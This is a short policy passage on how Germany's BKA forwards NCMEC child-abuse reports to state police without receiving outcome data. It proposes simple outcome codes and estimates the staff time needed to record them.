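The records needed for these measures often end up in different agencies. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's June answer, once the BKA has assessed a report and sent it to a state police force, the BKA cannot access later findings, including the suspect's age. Its staff therefore cannot learn which forwarded reports led investigators to a child, and nobody can use the results to improve how reports are ranked.

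State police could send the BKA a short code for each case, recording whether they identified a suspect, found a child or closed it. Coding the 16,000 cases that the BKA passes on in a year would take about 1,300 hours at five minutes each, which is less than one full-time post across all 16 states. Rupp and colleagues asked the government in September which measurable indicators the BKA uses to judge its specialist units, and which of its methods had done most to identify victims. With those codes, the BKA could answer both questions for its NCMEC work.
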